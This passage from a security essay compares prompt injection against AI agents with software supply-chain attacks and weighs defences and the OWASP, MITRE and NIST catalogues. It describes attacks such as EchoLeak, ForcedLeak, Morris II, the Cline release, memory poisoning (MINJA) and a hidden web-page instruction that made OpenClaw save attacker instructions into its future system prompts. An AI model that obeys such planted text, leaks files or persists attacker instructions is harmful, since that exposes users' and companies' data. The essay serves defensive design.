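Supply-chain checks would not stop a hijacked agent from misusing a tool the company has approved. Yang and colleagues point out that signatures and SBOMs can show that an email tool is genuine, but that an attacker can still get the agent to send confidential files with it. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak worked in a similar way, and neither needed to alter any software.

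Yang and colleagues also argue that attacks spread differently through agents than through ordinary dependencies. They say ordinary dependencies run in one direction, whereas one agent's output can become another agent's input. They cite Morris II, a demonstration in which a malicious message made an email assistant leak data and forward the message to others. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the Shai-Hulud worm also spread from package to package on npm. But Shai-Hulud had to run code, while Morris II needed only an assistant that followed written instructions and could send email.

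They propose three defences, which they do not test:

- **Registries** that use cryptography to tie each tool to a verified provider, so that an agent cannot pick a tool merely because its description fits.
- **Taint tracking**, which labels text from outside and blocks actions such as sending email if they derive from that text, until a person approves them or a program has cleaned the text.
- **A supervisor model** that examines each tool call before it takes effect.

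A registry would help against invented names and imitations, but it could still have admitted the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, because attackers published them with the project's own stolen credentials.

Taint tracking resembles CaMeL's labels. Yang and colleagues recognise that a text can lose its label when a model paraphrases it, so they propose adding a permanent record of where all the data came from. But if a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, that record does not show which document influenced the sentence. The safe rule is to label everything the model writes after reading outside text, which means every answer for an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports.

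The paper's proposed supervisor conflicts with its criticism of existing systems that use one model to guard another. The criticism is that the guard reads the same hostile text, but the supervisor would examine where the prompt came from as well as the action to be taken. Anthropic's auto mode reduces this problem by keeping web pages and files away from the reviewing model.

### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

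Supply-chain defenders assume they can eventually find a bad part and replace it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, casts doubt on this assumption for prompt injection. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-known attack on database commands. He does not discuss supply chains, but if prompt injection differs even from the attack it most resembles, comparing it with supply-chain attacks needs more care.

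His example is a system that asks a language model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This looks like SQL injection, which programmers can prevent with parameterised queries because a database engine handles commands and data differently.

A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C describes special training and markers around outside text as attempts to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not distinguish between them. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

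David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. Developers can fix an ordinary one by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but a model cannot make that check reliably. He therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do, and not to use one where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

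One recommended rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agent in ForcedLeak could not have read a company's other leads while handling a visitor's sales form, because the visitor cannot read them. Cline's agent would have had no shell while processing text from a stranger on GitHub, because a stranger cannot run commands on Cline's build machines.

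The rule is too strict for some useful agents. A stranger who opens an issue usually cannot label it, so even an agent that only applies labels has slightly more power than the person whose text it reads. The owner has to decide which extra powers would do little damage if a stranger controlled them.

David C's argument applies to the model itself, but a developer can still enforce a boundary around it. He cites the research behind CaMeL as one of the first major attempts to do this. CaMeL works best, however, for tasks whose steps the model can plan in advance.

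### Testing the analogy property by property

The practices that protect packages rely on six properties. Skills, tool descriptions and stored instruction files have most of them. Stored instruction files include system prompts and the project notes that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Emails and web pages have far fewer:

| Property | Skills | Tool descriptions | Stored instruction files | Emails | Web pages |
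|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable supplier | Often only an account name | Usually the server's operator | Yes | A sender the company did not choose | A site owner, who may not have written the text |
| A moment of admission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A stable identity | Yes, apart from linked pages | Yes, if the application compares hashes | Yes, if agents cannot edit them | Yes, but it is of little use | No |
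| An effect fixed by the content | No | No | No | No | No |
| A patch that removes the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The option of refusing the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |

A company can vet some suppliers of the text its AI assistant reads more easily than others. The company usually writes its own instruction files, and version control records who changed them. Skills and tools come from an account or operator that the company can approve or reject. An email also has a sender, but knowing who sent it helps little when the assistant's job is to answer strangers. On a web page, hostile text may be in a reader's comment that the site's owner has never seen.

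Somebody who installs a skill, connects a tool server or saves an instruction file can check it first, whereas an email arrives without the recipient's approval. A program can scan each email before the model reads it, but it has to classify new text within seconds, with no approved version for comparison. Microsoft's filter scanned emails this way and let EchoLeak's email through.

A hash can show that a skill or tool description has changed since somebody approved it. An email does not change after delivery, so there is no change for a hash to detect. A web page can change between visits, and a site can send one version to a reviewer and another to an agent.

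The same sentence may have a different effect on different models, even in an approved skill, because one model may treat it as an instruction when another doesn't. Malicious skill files succeeded more often on Gemini CLI than on Qwen Code. In the CaMeL tests, attacks that often hijacked GPT-4.1 never succeeded against GPT-5.5. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that some prompting attacks work on only one model, while others transfer to several.

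The effect of code also depends on its surroundings. LiteLLM 1.82.7, for example, did no harm until a program loaded the file that ran the gateway. But a developer can work out such conditions by reading the code, which is not possible with a skill. A company that switches to a new model should therefore retest its approved skills, even if every hash still matches.

Deleting a hostile sentence from a skill repairs the skill, but deleting a hostile email leaves the assistant just as susceptible to the next one, because the weakness is in the system that reads it. Blocking the email's wording does not help much either because, as David C points out, attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. After Salesforce closed the route that ForcedLeak used to send data out, researchers found two other routes that started from the same kind of form.

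**Refusal.** A company that rejects a skill loses only that skill. It can also block strangers' emails from an assistant that works mainly with internal documents, but a support assistant has to read them. It can limit a research agent to approved websites, though some of those sites may publish text from strangers.

Email resembles a supply chain more closely if the company treats the mailbox, rather than each message, as the component. Somebody connects the mailbox on a particular day, can disconnect it, and can be held accountable for it. When Cline connected its agent to public issues on 21 December 2025, an owner could have asked, before approving the connection, who would be able to write to the agent and what it could do in response. A company can record such channels in an inventory even though it cannot list the messages in advance.

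Documents in a search index are an intermediate case. An employee may choose which manuals to add but import thousands of customer reviews without reading them. NIST describes research in which a single poisoned document in such a collection could make a model serve several of the attacker's aims.

### When a web page becomes a stored instruction

Text can also move from one column of the table to another. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces a catalogue of attacks on AI, describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that caused OpenClaw to run a script. The script saved the attacker's instructions, which nobody had approved, as an instruction file that would be included in OpenClaw's future system prompts. This allowed the attacker to keep sending it commands.

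Attackers can exploit an agent's memory in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records in the memory through ordinary queries, without direct access to it. It succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

In both cases, the text gained lasting influence when the agent saved it, so a company can apply default-deny to what the agent saves. The agent should not be able to change its own instructions without a person's approval. Having a person approve every memory would be impractical for an assistant with thousands of customers, but the application can record who supplied each memory and use it only in that person's conversations. An attacker could then influence only the answers they receive.

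### Where OWASP, MITRE and NIST draw the line

The main public catalogues list prompt injection and supply-chain attacks separately, but the two categories overlap where a component consists of instructions. In August 2026, OWASP, the software-security foundation, updated its list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first, and that supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data and models each have their own entry.

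The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only incidents. OWASP says companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because practitioners overrate the threat. Classification could also affect the count. For example, a database might record the Cline incident as a supply-chain attack because users received an unauthorised release.

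The two kinds of attack overlap more in OWASP's separate list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do, and "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities", which include compromised tools and prompts. Auth0, a company that sells login software, gives third-party prompt templates as an example of the supply-chain entry. A poisoned third-party template that changes an agent's goal therefore belongs under both entries.

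A company that divides its work by OWASP's headings might give prompt injection to the team that builds its assistant and supply-chain risks to the team that approves packages. Both teams could do their jobs well and still miss an attack like the one on Cline, which probably began in an issue title and ended in a package registry. OWASP (2026) publishes mappings from its list to the other catalogues, which can help the teams find connections between the two risks.

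MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. The ATLAS entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers hardware, data, software and models. The *Data* entry covers datasets and the labels people add to them, so an email that an agent reads while working does not count. A web page that carries a prompt injection comes under *Drive-by Compromise*, together with pages that deliver ordinary malicious code to visitors.

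In MITRE's ATLAS, *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a publisher who releases a legitimate component, gains users and then sends out a malicious update. The postmark-mcp case fits this description. MITRE notes that people often examine a component most closely when they first consider adopting it. In PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS, the examples for one technique include both a prompt injection, HiddenLayer's web page, and a supply-chain attack through a poisoned skill.

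One incident can involve several ATLAS techniques, so the catalogue is useful for reconstructing an attack. An investigator could record prompt injection as the start of the Cline attack and supply-chain compromise as its result. But a team that checks its defences against one technique at a time may be able to stop each one and still not notice that two of its workflows share a cache.

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes these attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data or a model can carry out a poisoning attack, which NIST treats as a supply-chain attack, while one who controls a document or web page that a model reads at run time can use indirect prompt injection.

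Replacing a web page can be either data poisoning or indirect prompt injection, depending on how the page is used. NIST describes datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. If some of the domains expire, an attacker can buy them and replace the pages before a laboratory downloads them for training. This is data poisoning, and the laboratory can detect it if the dataset's publisher supplied a hash of each original page. If an agent visits the same page while answering a question, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the agent normally has no earlier hash to compare it with.

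A team that follows NIST's taxonomy would ask who can change the text its model reads, which is a good question for an attack like ForcedLeak. But the taxonomy concentrates on attacks that exploit how models learn and respond. It mentions ordinary software dependencies without analysing them in detail, so a team that relied on it alone could neglect a poisoned package such as LiteLLM. Cisco similarly notes that NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI leaves out supply-chain attacks because they are not specific to a model.

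OWASP and NIST categorise these attacks differently but give similar design advice. OWASP recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. NIST advises developers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. For poisoned models, it recommends treating the model as an untrusted component.

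### What a team would buy, check and neglect

The category still affects where a team spends its time and money:

| What the team takes prompt injection to be | What it buys | What it checks | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supply-chain attack | Inventory and signing tools, a private registry | Packages, skills and tool servers before use | Emails and web pages, which have no approved version |
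| Code injection, like SQL injection | Filters and attack detectors | Whether known attacks get through | What the agent can do after a reworded attack succeeds |
| The misuse of a confusable deputy | Sandboxes, narrow permissions, logging | The worst action a stranger's message could cause | Whether its skills and tools are themselves hostile |
| An attack on a run-time supply chain | Tool registries, data tracking, a supervisor model | Where everything the agent reads came from | Hostile text from a source it trusts |

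A team in the first row could have a complete SBOM and signed releases and still run an agent like Cline's. A team in the second row may buy a filter and believe it has solved the problem. David C tells buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

The confusable-deputy approach gives the best protection against strangers' messages. It also encourages a team to record what the model reads, writes and does. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Cline's nightly jobs failed in unusual ways for several days, two weeks before the unauthorised release.

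Narrow permissions help less against a hostile tool that misuses the access it needs. An email tool must be able to send email. Limiting postmark-mcp to that task would therefore not have stopped it from copying every message to its developer, but pinning the last good version would have.

Treating everything as a run-time supply chain covers both kinds of input but can rely too heavily on provenance. If an attacker hijacks a supplier's account, the company may correctly record that a message came from that account and trust it for that reason.

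A team can combine the approaches. If somebody with the necessary authority approved the exact text, it can direct the agent within the limits the approver set. Otherwise, the agent should have only the privileges of the text's author, plus any small extra powers the owner has accepted. The furniture retailer could approve its refund skill by hash and let the assistant pay refunds of up to £100. When a customer's email asks for a refund, the program that makes payments would still check that the order belongs to that customer and has not already been refunded. The email could then lead to a refund the customer was not entitled to, but it could not make the assistant send money to somebody else or reveal another customer's order.
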